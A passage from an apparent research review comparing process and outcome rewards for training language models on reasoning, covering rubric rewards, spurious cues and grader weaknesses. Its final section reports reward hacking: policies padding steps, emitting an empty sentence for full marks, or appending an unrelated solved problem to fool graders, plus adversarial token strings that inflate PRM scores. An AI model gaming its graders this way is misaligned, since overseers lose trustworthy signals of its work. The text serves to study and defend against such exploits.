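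### Training with a rubric for each problem

Yuan and colleagues found unsound reasoning behind 38% of the right answers from a policy trained on outcome rewards. To address this, they built a rubric reward model in three stages and tested it.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The schemes target common kinds of false positive, for example by requiring an explicit link between steps, and are meant to accept any valid method. Yuan and colleagues dropped problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.
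2. Gemini used these schemes to score responses from the baseline policy and from itself. In a manual check of 1,320 scores, 12 were too high and 7 too low.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to predict the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the second phase, its reward was 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its score and Gemini's.

The rubric model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small language model given a list of error types and 0.38 for an existing PRM. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged responses that are unsound with the share of unsound responses that are flagged. But 17.6% of the responses that got full marks from the rubric model were false positives, so a policy could earn the highest reward with unsound reasoning.

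Yuan and colleagues then trained a second copy of the policy with the same settings, but replaced the outcome reward with the rubric score. They compared the two policies on AIME 2024 by standard pass@1024 and by verified pass@1024, which requires Gemini to accept the reasoning.

| Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified | 26.7% | 62.6% |
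| Gap | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |

The verified rate rose by 35.9 points and the standard rate by 26.0, narrowing the gap between them by 9.9 points. Most of the improvement in the verified rate therefore came with an increase in problems solved by any means. A larger policy, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern. Pass@1024 also requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, so it measures a policy's best performance, not how often it takes a shortcut.

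Yuan and colleagues counted errors by type. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that offer more chances for small mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, a point is reflected, moved up two units and reflected again, and this round is performed six times. The task is to find the starting point from the final one. The outcome-trained policy confused single operations with whole rounds and undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because any two rounds cancel out. The rubric-trained policy proved that two rounds cancel out and answered correctly, but then made an arithmetic slip while checking its work. Both solutions count as false positives, although only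 the first reached the right answer by luck.

The counts have a serious limitation because they leave out every response that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. Yuan and colleagues explain that the rubric reward couldn't have corrected the errors in those responses. But a policy trained on rubric scores would also be most likely to keep or learn those errors, so leaving them out probably makes the rubric-trained policy look better than it is.

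Yuan and colleagues collected human annotations to check Gemini's reliability. These annotations allow a comparison without that exclusion, and the difference is far smaller.

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers read | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound, by human judgement | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Unsound, by Gemini's judgement | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

A difference between 38% and 33% could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The two policies gave almost the same number of unsound right answers, but the rubric-trained policy gave 304 sound ones and the other gave 251. The reward may have changed which errors the policy made, replacing miracle steps with minor slips, but these annotations don't show a large fall in the overall rate of unsound reasoning.

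They do offer some evidence that the rubric-trained policy did not learn to get unsound solutions past Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and judged the results. If it had, Gemini should have accepted more of its unsound solutions than of the outcome-trained policy's. Gemini accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained policy and 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained policy.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the gains in problem-solving. Gemini, a much stronger model, wrote the rubrics, so the rubric-trained policy learned from Gemini's knowledge of each problem and the outcome-trained policy did not. Having Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, would help to separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of Gemini's knowledge. They judged this too expensive because it would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead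 of one. The rubric score also runs from 0 to 10, so the policy can learn from partial progress on problems where all of its answers are wrong.

### Penalising flawed right answers

In Ding and colleagues' outcome-trained policy, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. They tested a simpler change, which gave a reward of 1 to right answers with sound reasoning, 0 to right answers with flawed reasoning and −1 to wrong answers. With GRPO, right answers with flawed reasoning have a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound ones in the group, and a negative advantage when sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The policy can therefore learn from shortcuts early in training but is penalized for them later.

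This schedule addresses the slow early improvement seen with stricter rewards. In an earlier trial, Ding and colleagues gave right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The policy improved more slowly at first than with outcome rewards, but it eventually did significantly better on AIME 2024.

With the milder penalty, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The resulting policies were more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards, the reasoning behind their correct answers was sounder, and accuracy no longer dropped late in training. The gains extended to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and didn't require longer responses.

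Ding and colleagues directly counted correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, which makes their experiment more informative about shortcuts than most. But they used the same model, Qwen3-32B, to locate errors in the training data for their 4-billion-parameter grader and to judge the final policies. The new reward also did better in a manual check.

Ding and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the trained grader with the untrained model it was built from, so the grader's accuracy mattered. They also tried replacing the simple penalty with a reward that gave more detailed feedback, the share of steps completed before the first error. The policy improved early and then stalled because it learned to leave out steps it was unsure of, and this reward did worse than the simple penalty.

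### Experiments that mainly measure accuracy

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares five conditions on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the human-written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A program does the matching, so no stronger language model is involved.

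| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

Process rewards produced the most accurate policy, but not the best reasoning. Palandye and colleagues examined traces from 45 of the problems, chosen to cover a range of difficulty.

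| Measure on 45 problems | Untrained | Outcome only | Process only | 90% process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 56% | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| Deviation from reference length, in steps | 3.00 | 3.64 | 6.49 | 3.49 |
| Steps matching the reference | 79% | 77% | 64% | 84% |

In Palandye and colleagues' results, the outcome-trained policy did better than the process-only policy on all three measures, although they state the opposite about validity and length in their abstract. The process-only policy wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. It matched the reference on fewer steps than the untrained model did, even though it was rewarded for matching steps. The policy trained on 90% process and 10% outcome rewards had the best traces, so a small outcome component may have kept the reasoning coherent.

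All of these differences are uncertain. Each condition had only one training run, so random variation could explain why adding 10% process reward did worse than adding none. On 45 problems, the gap between 22% and 40% is only eight traces. The validity measure also includes traces with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers came from shortcuts. Denser feedback alone would be expected to improve accuracy, since the reference solutions give the policy information about every intermediate calculation.

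A larger comparison found that process rewards can also lower accuracy. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared several ways of using the same PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on hard MATH problems, and evaluated the trained models on 500 MATH test problems.

| Method | Responses per problem in training | Accuracy |
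|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| Process score added directly | 8 | 67.8% |
| Reward for each step | 4 | 65.7% |
| PRM used to discard responses | 4 | 63.0% |
| Process score centred for wrong answers | 4 | 74.1% |
| Process score centred for wrong answers | 8 | 74.9% |

Adding the process score directly gave almost the same results as outcome rewards when both used the same number of responses. The two methods that did worse than outcome rewards used fewer responses, which may partly explain their worse results.

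The successful method subtracts the average process score of the wrong answers in a group from each wrong answer's score. Wrong answers then get no bonus on average, however fluent they are. One example task is to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. The policy's solution sets all four variables equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The PRM gives this tidy solution a score of 0.736. The average for wrong answers in its group is 0.643, so its bonus shrinks to 0.093.

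This correction targets good-looking reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Right answers keep their full process score, so a shortcut that reaches the right answer earns less than a sound solution only to the extent that the PRM detects the flaw. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues didn't count how many right answers came from unsound reasoning, so their gains in accuracy provide little evidence about shortcuts. The gains were also less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter policy. It solved 81.5% of the MATH problems, compared with 77.3% for the stronger outcome-trained baseline, but only 57.0% of the AMC 2023 problems, compared with 66.0%.

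### How much unsound reasoning there is to remove

Process rewards can't remove many shortcuts from a benchmark where policies rarely take them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers and valid reasoning almost always occurred together on MATH-500 for all the models tested, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right one. When the same models had to choose the better of two responses, a task with only two possible answers, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons.

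Yuan and colleagues' annotations show that rates differ greatly between benchmarks, which may explain why the high rates they found seem to conflict with this result. The table combines their outcome-trained and rubric-trained policies.

| Benchmark | Right answers read | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) |

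Correct answers with unsound reasoning were about three to four times as common on the competition problems as on MATH-500. The number of possible answers can't fully explain this difference, because all of these benchmarks mostly have open-ended answers. Harder problems also give a policy more incentive to guess or skip a step, and they often require a proof that no other answer exists.

The rate also determines how many solutions someone has to read. A researcher needs about 350 right answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 14% to 10% takes about 1,000. These figures are for independent responses, so an experiment with several responses to each problem needs more.

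## Spurious cues and performance on unfamiliar data

Advocates also expect process rewards to make a policy rely less on spurious cues. The mathematics experiments provide little evidence on this. Some test policies on harder problems than those used in training, but a policy can fail a harder problem for reasons unrelated to spurious cues. To detect reliance on a cue, a researcher has to test the policy on data where the cue no longer predicts the answer.

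### Removing or reversing the cue

Accuracy on familiar data can't reveal whether a policy relies on a cue, because the cue still works there. The policy that uses the cue can even look better. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Of Chains and Gains* by planting cues in an image-rating task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to predict how highly people rate an image's quality. They rewarded it based on its predicted rating and the response's format, not its reasoning. Each prompt also stated that the image came from a good or a bad source. For one policy, this statement matched the image's quality about 90% of the time. For a control policy, they shuffled the statements so that they predicted nothing. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

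| Statement in the test data | Policy trained with predictive statements | Control policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts quality, as in training | 0.881 | 0.823 |
| Shuffled | 0.550 | 0.821 |
| Reversed | −0.027 | 0.819 |
| Removed | 0.781 | 0.821 |

A developer who saw only the first row would choose the wrong policy. Reversing the statements makes that policy's ratings worthless, while the control policy's ratings hardly change. Even a neutral sentence had an effect when it appeared eight times with good images and once with bad ones. Reversing this pattern lowered the correlation from 0.891 to 0.594.

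Before training, the model already tended to follow the statements about the source, and reversing them cut its correlation from 0.727 to 0.407. Training with shuffled statements removed this tendency without any process reward. Outcome rewards can teach a policy to ignore a cue if the training data contradict it often enough. A process reward would be most useful when the developer doesn't know about the cue or can't collect such data. Spurious cues also arise without anyone planting them, and on SpuriVerse, a test set based on real-world examples, *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL by 2.9 percentage points.

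### A penalty for needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used a planted cue to test a process reward. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where it doesn't. They put a label that looked like a web page's reference number before every factual question. They then tested the policy on mathematics problems with and without the label.

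For the process reward, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each use of a tool was necessary. Each unnecessary use cost half a point:

R = R_outcome − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary uses)

The table shows how often each policy searched on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | DeepMath, with label | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with label | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
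| No label in training | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Label, outcome reward | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Label, outcome reward and penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The policy trained on outcome rewards got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right with the label and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only final answers could easily have missed the needless searches. The penalty almost eliminated these searches, and accuracy on GSM8K was higher with the penalty.

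This is the clearest evidence that a process reward can remove the effect of a planted cue, but the penalty may have discouraged searching in general. The judge counts a search as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer without it, and a competent model can answer many factual questions from memory. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the penalised policy searched on factual questions, and a policy that never searched would also score zero on this test. Each result comes from a single 30-step training run.

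Changing the training data also worked. When the cue was a formatting instruction instead of a label and appeared only on factual questions, it raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase fell to 11.7 points when 20% of the training problems with this instruction were mathematics problems, and it disappeared at 30%. To have much effect, a cue also had to accompany a skill that the policy was learning. Cues attached to mathematics problems produced little needless use of Python on factual questions, and the policy had made almost no progress on mathematics during training.

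The penalty targets the decision that the cue distorts, but a process reward that checks something else may leave the cue's influence intact. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models misleading captions, such as one stating that the wrong side of an object faces the camera. Training on a mixture of correct and incorrect captions brought accuracy under misleading captions close to its normal level. Rewarding answers that agreed with the written reasoning restored that agreement, but when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the mixed captions, training became unstable and risked collapsing onto shortcuts. A model that relies on a false caption can still pass a consistency check, because its reasoning and answer can both follow the caption.

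### Memorised answers in mathematics and medicine

Memorising answers is another shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this shortcut by fine-tuning it on the answers to about 5,000 problems in each subject, with worked reasoning for only a fifth of them. They then used the same problems for reinforcement learning and compared several rewards.

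One method was a standard process reward, in which a model grades each trace on its own. The researchers' own method, HIPPO, has the policy attempt each problem again with the correct answer in the prompt, which tends to produce traces that justify a known answer instead of deriving it. A small judge model compares each normal trace that reached the right answer with several of these, and the normal trace earns the process reward if it wins more than half the comparisons.

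| Training | Mathematics and general reasoning | Medicine and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Then outcome reward | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Then standard process reward | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Then HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

The standard process reward did worse than outcome rewards in both subjects, and in medicine it removed nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues blame the grader. When small models graded traces one at a time, two of the three tested were right only 53% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. Comparing a trace with a known example of the shortcut is easier than grading it alone.

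HIPPO's gains over outcome rewards were larger on unfamiliar questions, as expected if the policy relied less on memory. It gained 1.0 point on DeepScaleR, the source of the mathematics training problems, and 3.4 points on a broad test of other subjects. In medicine, it gained 0.5 points on the source of the training problems and an average of 2.7 points on the other five sets, although one set of genetics questions accounted for more than half of that average gain.

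### Glare mistaken for a sign of forgery

Face anti-spoofing is the task of telling whether a camera is looking at a live person or at a printed photo, a screen or a mask. A program can check a model's verdict but not its reasons. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, describe a model that rejects genuine faces because of glare. In one example, it mistakes light reflecting off a man's forehead and glasses for light reflecting off a screen. If glare often accompanies fakes in the training photos, a model can earn reward by treating it as a sign of forgery, but real skin also shines under some lighting.

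Yu and Yu split the expected reward for a right verdict into two parts:

E[R] = P(right verdict, grounded reasoning) + P(right verdict, shortcut)

Reasoning is grounded if it rests on evidence in the image. A policy that is right 90% of the time receives an average reward of 0.9, whether 80% of its responses are right by grounded reasoning and 10% by shortcuts, or the other way round. The two policies would differ only on photos where the shortcut fails.

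To favour grounded reasoning, Yu and Yu added a process reward. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 14,000 written analyses of photos from the CelebA-Spoof dataset, then trained it by GRPO with the reward

R = 0.1 R_format + 0.5 R_verdict + 0.4 R_judge.

The judge is a larger vision-language model that receives the image and the true label. It scores whether the cited evidence is in the image, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the trace applies expert knowledge correctly. Evidence makes up half of the judge's score and the other two criteria a quarter each. A correct verdict based entirely on invented evidence can still earn a reward of 0.8 out of 1 if it gets full marks on the other criteria, whereas a gated reward could have given it zero.

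The table shows the average of the error rates on genuine and fake faces, so guessing would score 0.5 and lower is better. CLIP is an image model that Yu and Yu fine-tuned to classify the photos without writing any reasoning.

| Model | CelebA-Spoof (familiar) | LCC-FASD (unfamiliar) | MSU-MFSD (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP classifier | 0.098 | 0.282 | 0.410 |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
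| Format and verdict rewards | 0.033 | 0.270 | 0.429 |
| Judge weight 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.281 | 0.417 |
| Judge weight 0.4 | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.409 |
| Judge weight 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.280 | 0.435 |

Yu and Yu attribute the better results on the harder dataset, MSU-MFSD, to the judge, but the evidence is thin. Three runs with a judge weight of 0.4 scored 0.409, 0.404 and 0.427 there, and the last score nearly matches that of the single run without a judge. All three did slightly worse than that run on LCC-FASD. Raising the weight to 0.5 removed the benefit on MSU-MFSD, as did some changes to the other training settings. Even the best policies did not do much better than guessing on MSU-MFSD, and CLIP did about as well without reasoning.

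The new datasets also differ from the old one in cameras, lighting and types of fake, so a lower error rate doesn't show that the policy stopped relying on glare. Yu and Yu examined 94 genuine faces that the fine-tuned model rejected and the new policy accepted, and report that the new reasoning was grounded in the image. But in the example of the man with glasses, the new policy accepts the face because the portrait is sharp and well lit, with the eyes, nose and mouth clearly visible. A good printed photo could have all these features, so the reasoning, though accurate about the image, is little evidence that the face is real.

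Yu and Yu also state that a process reward reduces the variance of the policy gradient, the estimated direction in which training should change the policy, whenever the reward correlates with grounded reasoning. They offer no proof or measurement, and the claim isn't generally true. Suppose that every verdict is right, but only a quarter of the traces are grounded and the rest are shortcuts. A verdict reward gives every response 1, so all advantages are zero and the gradient is always zero, with no variance. If a process reward adds 1 for grounded traces, the advantages before division by the standard deviation are +0.75 for grounded traces and −0.25 for shortcuts, so the gradient now varies with the sampled responses.

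If training adjusts only the log-odds of writing a grounded trace, each grounded response contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 to the gradient and each shortcut contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average contribution rises from 0 to about 0.19, and the variance from 0 to about 0.05. The process reward helps here because it gives the policy something to learn, even though it adds variance.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

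Spurious cues also affect models trained to judge other models' responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that these judges often reach the right verdict for flawed reasons. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first broke the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed. But o3 had checked the length and the name, while o3-mini praised the second response for its emojis and for stating that its adverts were under 100 characters.

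To measure such differences, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split the experts' explanations into separate reasons. Another model then matched each of the judge's reasons with at most one of these, so that a vague reason couldn't match several specific ones. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' reasons that it matches. In the example, o3 scored 75% and o3-mini 0%.

They then trained judges with a gated reward:

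R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them early:

R_rationale = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

Precision at a given position is the share of reasons up to that position that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.21.

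| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, familiar kinds of task | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Outcome rewards made the judges' reasons worse even as their verdicts improved. The gated reward reversed this decline, but rationale consistency on creative writing, which had different annotators, was only 1.4 points higher than before training. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kinds of reasons found in the training data.

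The verdicts are better evidence because they don't depend on matching anyone's wording. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the gated reward raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style. It also raised accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests harder reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained the judge on reasons alone, without the outcome reward, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

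Wang and colleagues also used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train other models. On the creative writing part of the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the model trained with the gated judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. They suggest that creative writing benefited more because its prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge overlooks. Better judging evidently carried over to the models trained with it, but the gated judge was also trained on detailed human explanations that were not used to train the other judge, which may account for some of the gain.

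### Sound strategies that don't carry over

A policy can also fail on unfamiliar data after learning to reason well on familiar data. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards through functions on strings of digits. Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the policy has to find two inputs that produce the output 31. It can derive them by working out that the 3 came from 3 or 8 and the 1 from 1 or 6, or it can enumerate inputs, trying 00, 01, 02 and so on.

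With an outcome reward, the policy solved about 90% of familiar kinds of problems and used derivation on 85% of them. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways. When they only asked for more solutions, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three variations, which were harder, use of derivation fell below 50%, and accuracy dropped to 6% when the functions changed the length of the string. In most failures, the policy kept listing candidates until it ran out of space.

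Pang and Wang stress that this isn't reward hacking, since the policy had learned a valid method. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't by itself prove that a policy relied on a spurious cue. The result also suggests a limit to process rewards, because a grader of the training traces would have found mostly sound derivations and had little to correct.

Changing the training problems helped instead. Pang and Wang replaced half of them with functions that have only one possible input for each output, while still rewarding only outcomes. Accuracy on familiar problems stayed about the same, but the policy used derivation almost twice as often on unfamiliar problems and solved many more of them.

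They explain this by the indirect credit that outcome rewards give to individual steps. They show that, with large groups, the average GRPO update credits each step in proportion to how much it raises the chance of success. A derivation step can rule out many candidates, while a guess rules out only one, and this difference matters more when there is a single solution. Like any step score based on the chance of success, this update would also credit a step that follows a reliable spurious cue.

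Using derivation more often didn't always improve accuracy, either. When three-quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the policy used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than when trained on an even mixture. It had less practice finding several solutions and made more mistakes in its derivations.

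## When the policy exploits the grader of the reasoning

A process reward keeps shortcuts rare only if the grader still recognises them after the policy has trained against it. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of traces can't establish this, because training pushes the policy toward traces that the grader gets wrong. Some earlier collapses, such as PURE's when step scores were summed, came from how the scores were combined, but policies have also learned to produce bad reasoning that the grader itself scores highly.

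### Changing the wording and the logic of a trace

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested open PRMs for mathematics under increasing pressure. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score as the reward.

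They first had GPT-4o edit existing traces and questions. Some edits changed only the wording, which should not affect the reward from a good PRM. Others broke the reasoning or its link to the question, which should lower the reward sharply. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
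| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a baseless assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording hardly affected either process reward model (PRM), but both missed much of the broken logic. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's reward for a trace by only 0.07, which suggests that it mostly checks whether the steps fit together. On average, an unrelated question lowered Qwen's reward more than Skywork's. This doesn't support Tiwari and colleagues' description of the two PRMs as having opposite weaknesses, with Skywork reliably penalising an unrelated question and Qwen missing it.

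Next, they searched for strings of tokens that raise the reward of a flawed solution. A string of 100 tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average reward on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack barely changed the larger Skywork PRM's reward and slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's. The search needs access to the PRM's internals and doesn't produce natural text, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not that a policy would find it.

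### Elaborate errors and empty sentences

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. In their abstract, they summarise both runs as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

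The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% came from content that the PRM overvalues rather than from better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

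Rephrasing ordinary traces had lowered Skywork's reward by only 0.02. The two tests used different sizes of the PRM, which may explain part of the difference. But we would also expect a difference if the policy had learned phrasings that the PRM overvalues and that ordinary traces rarely contain. A developer who tested only ordinary traces would have concluded that style didn't matter.

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a PRM that checks only for errors gives it full marks.

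Both runs used a very small policy and a few problems that were nearly all too hard for it, so the PRMs had almost no sound solutions to reward. Neither run used an outcome reward, and adding one would have made the empty sentence worthless. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit these PRMs almost completely, but under conditions that a developer would normally avoid.

### Solving a different problem

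*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitation with a larger policy, more problems and better graders. Its process graders are 14-billion-parameter language models that write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. One version also explains each verdict. A larger model produced the graders' training labels by checking every solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. Rahman and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, using the grader's final verdict as the reward and no reference answers.

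In their first runs, both process graders were giving a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. An outcome grader, a similar model that judges only whether the answer is right, worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly. Accuracy on test problems dropped to nearly zero in every run. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one with a correct solution. The graders judged the appended problem instead of the original and gave full marks.

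So the more detailed graders failed sooner. But they were all language models, and a program that compares the answer with a reference would have rejected these responses.

Rahman and colleagues fixed this with a format rule that allowed a reward only if the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. They also tried using the verdicts on individual steps, and each way of doing so created a new incentive.

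| Use of the step verdicts | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| The share of correct steps makes up 40% of the reward | To split simple operations into many steps |
| Correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones get no advantage | To add even more steps |
| Each step's reward is divided by the number of steps | To write the whole solution as one step |

Like padding, splitting correct steps into smaller ones raises the share of steps that are correct without fixing the wrong ones. In one example, the policy took 19 steps to solve a problem early in training and 39 steps on the same problem later. Long solutions also made the grader less reliable, because it flagged few of their wrong steps.

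With the format rule in place, training on the final verdict was stable. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the grader that explained its verdicts, 44.1% with the version that gave no explanations, and 43.9% with ordinary RLVR, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Averaging over 16 attempts at each problem gives less noisy figures of 45.2%, 40.3% and 41.4%, respectively. The grader with explanations therefore beat RLVR, which uses a program to check answers against the correct ones. But Rahman and colleagues measured only accuracy, not how sound the reasoning was, and the format rule blocks only the exploit that prompted it.

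### Why PRMs pass wrong steps

The training data may explain some of these weaknesses. In PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that a PRM trained to label each step separately on such data becomes biased towards labelling steps "correct". On a benchmark of reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones.

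Agrawal and colleagues prove that wrongly accepting responses does lasting damage when a grader picks one response from many. Suppose that a share p of the responses is correct, and that the grader accepts all of these along with a fraction α of the others. As the number of responses grows, the chance of picking a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If 10% of responses are correct and the grader accepts half of the wrong ones, at most 18% of the accepted responses are correct, however many the policy writes. If the grader accepts only 5% of the wrong ones, the limit is 69%. If it never accepts a wrong response, every accepted response is correct, and rejecting some correct ones only means that the policy has to write more responses.

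Wrongful rejections can do harm. The theorem treats the two kinds of error separately, but if a grader that accepts 5% of wrong responses also rejects half of the correct ones, the limit falls from 69% to 53%. As with a gated reward, the ratio of the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses determines the outcome.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same opening, one correct and one wrong. The loss for each pair is

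−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small only if the correct step scores well above the wrong one. Since every pair contains one of each, the PRM gains nothing by leaning towards "correct".

Agrawal and colleagues create more wrong steps without new labels by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it as the next one. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation might appear before the algebra that leads to it. The root is right, but the steps before it don't justify it. This closely resembles a miracle step, so the method might help against that shortcut in particular.

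PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps it accepted fell from 95% to 87%. The ratio of correct-step to wrong-step acceptance improved from about 1.4 to 1.9, but a PRM that accepts nearly half of all wrong steps still leaves a policy plenty to exploit. In a small test with GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems when trained with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM. The PRISM-trained policy also did better on two harder benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. Neither policy solved any AIME problems.

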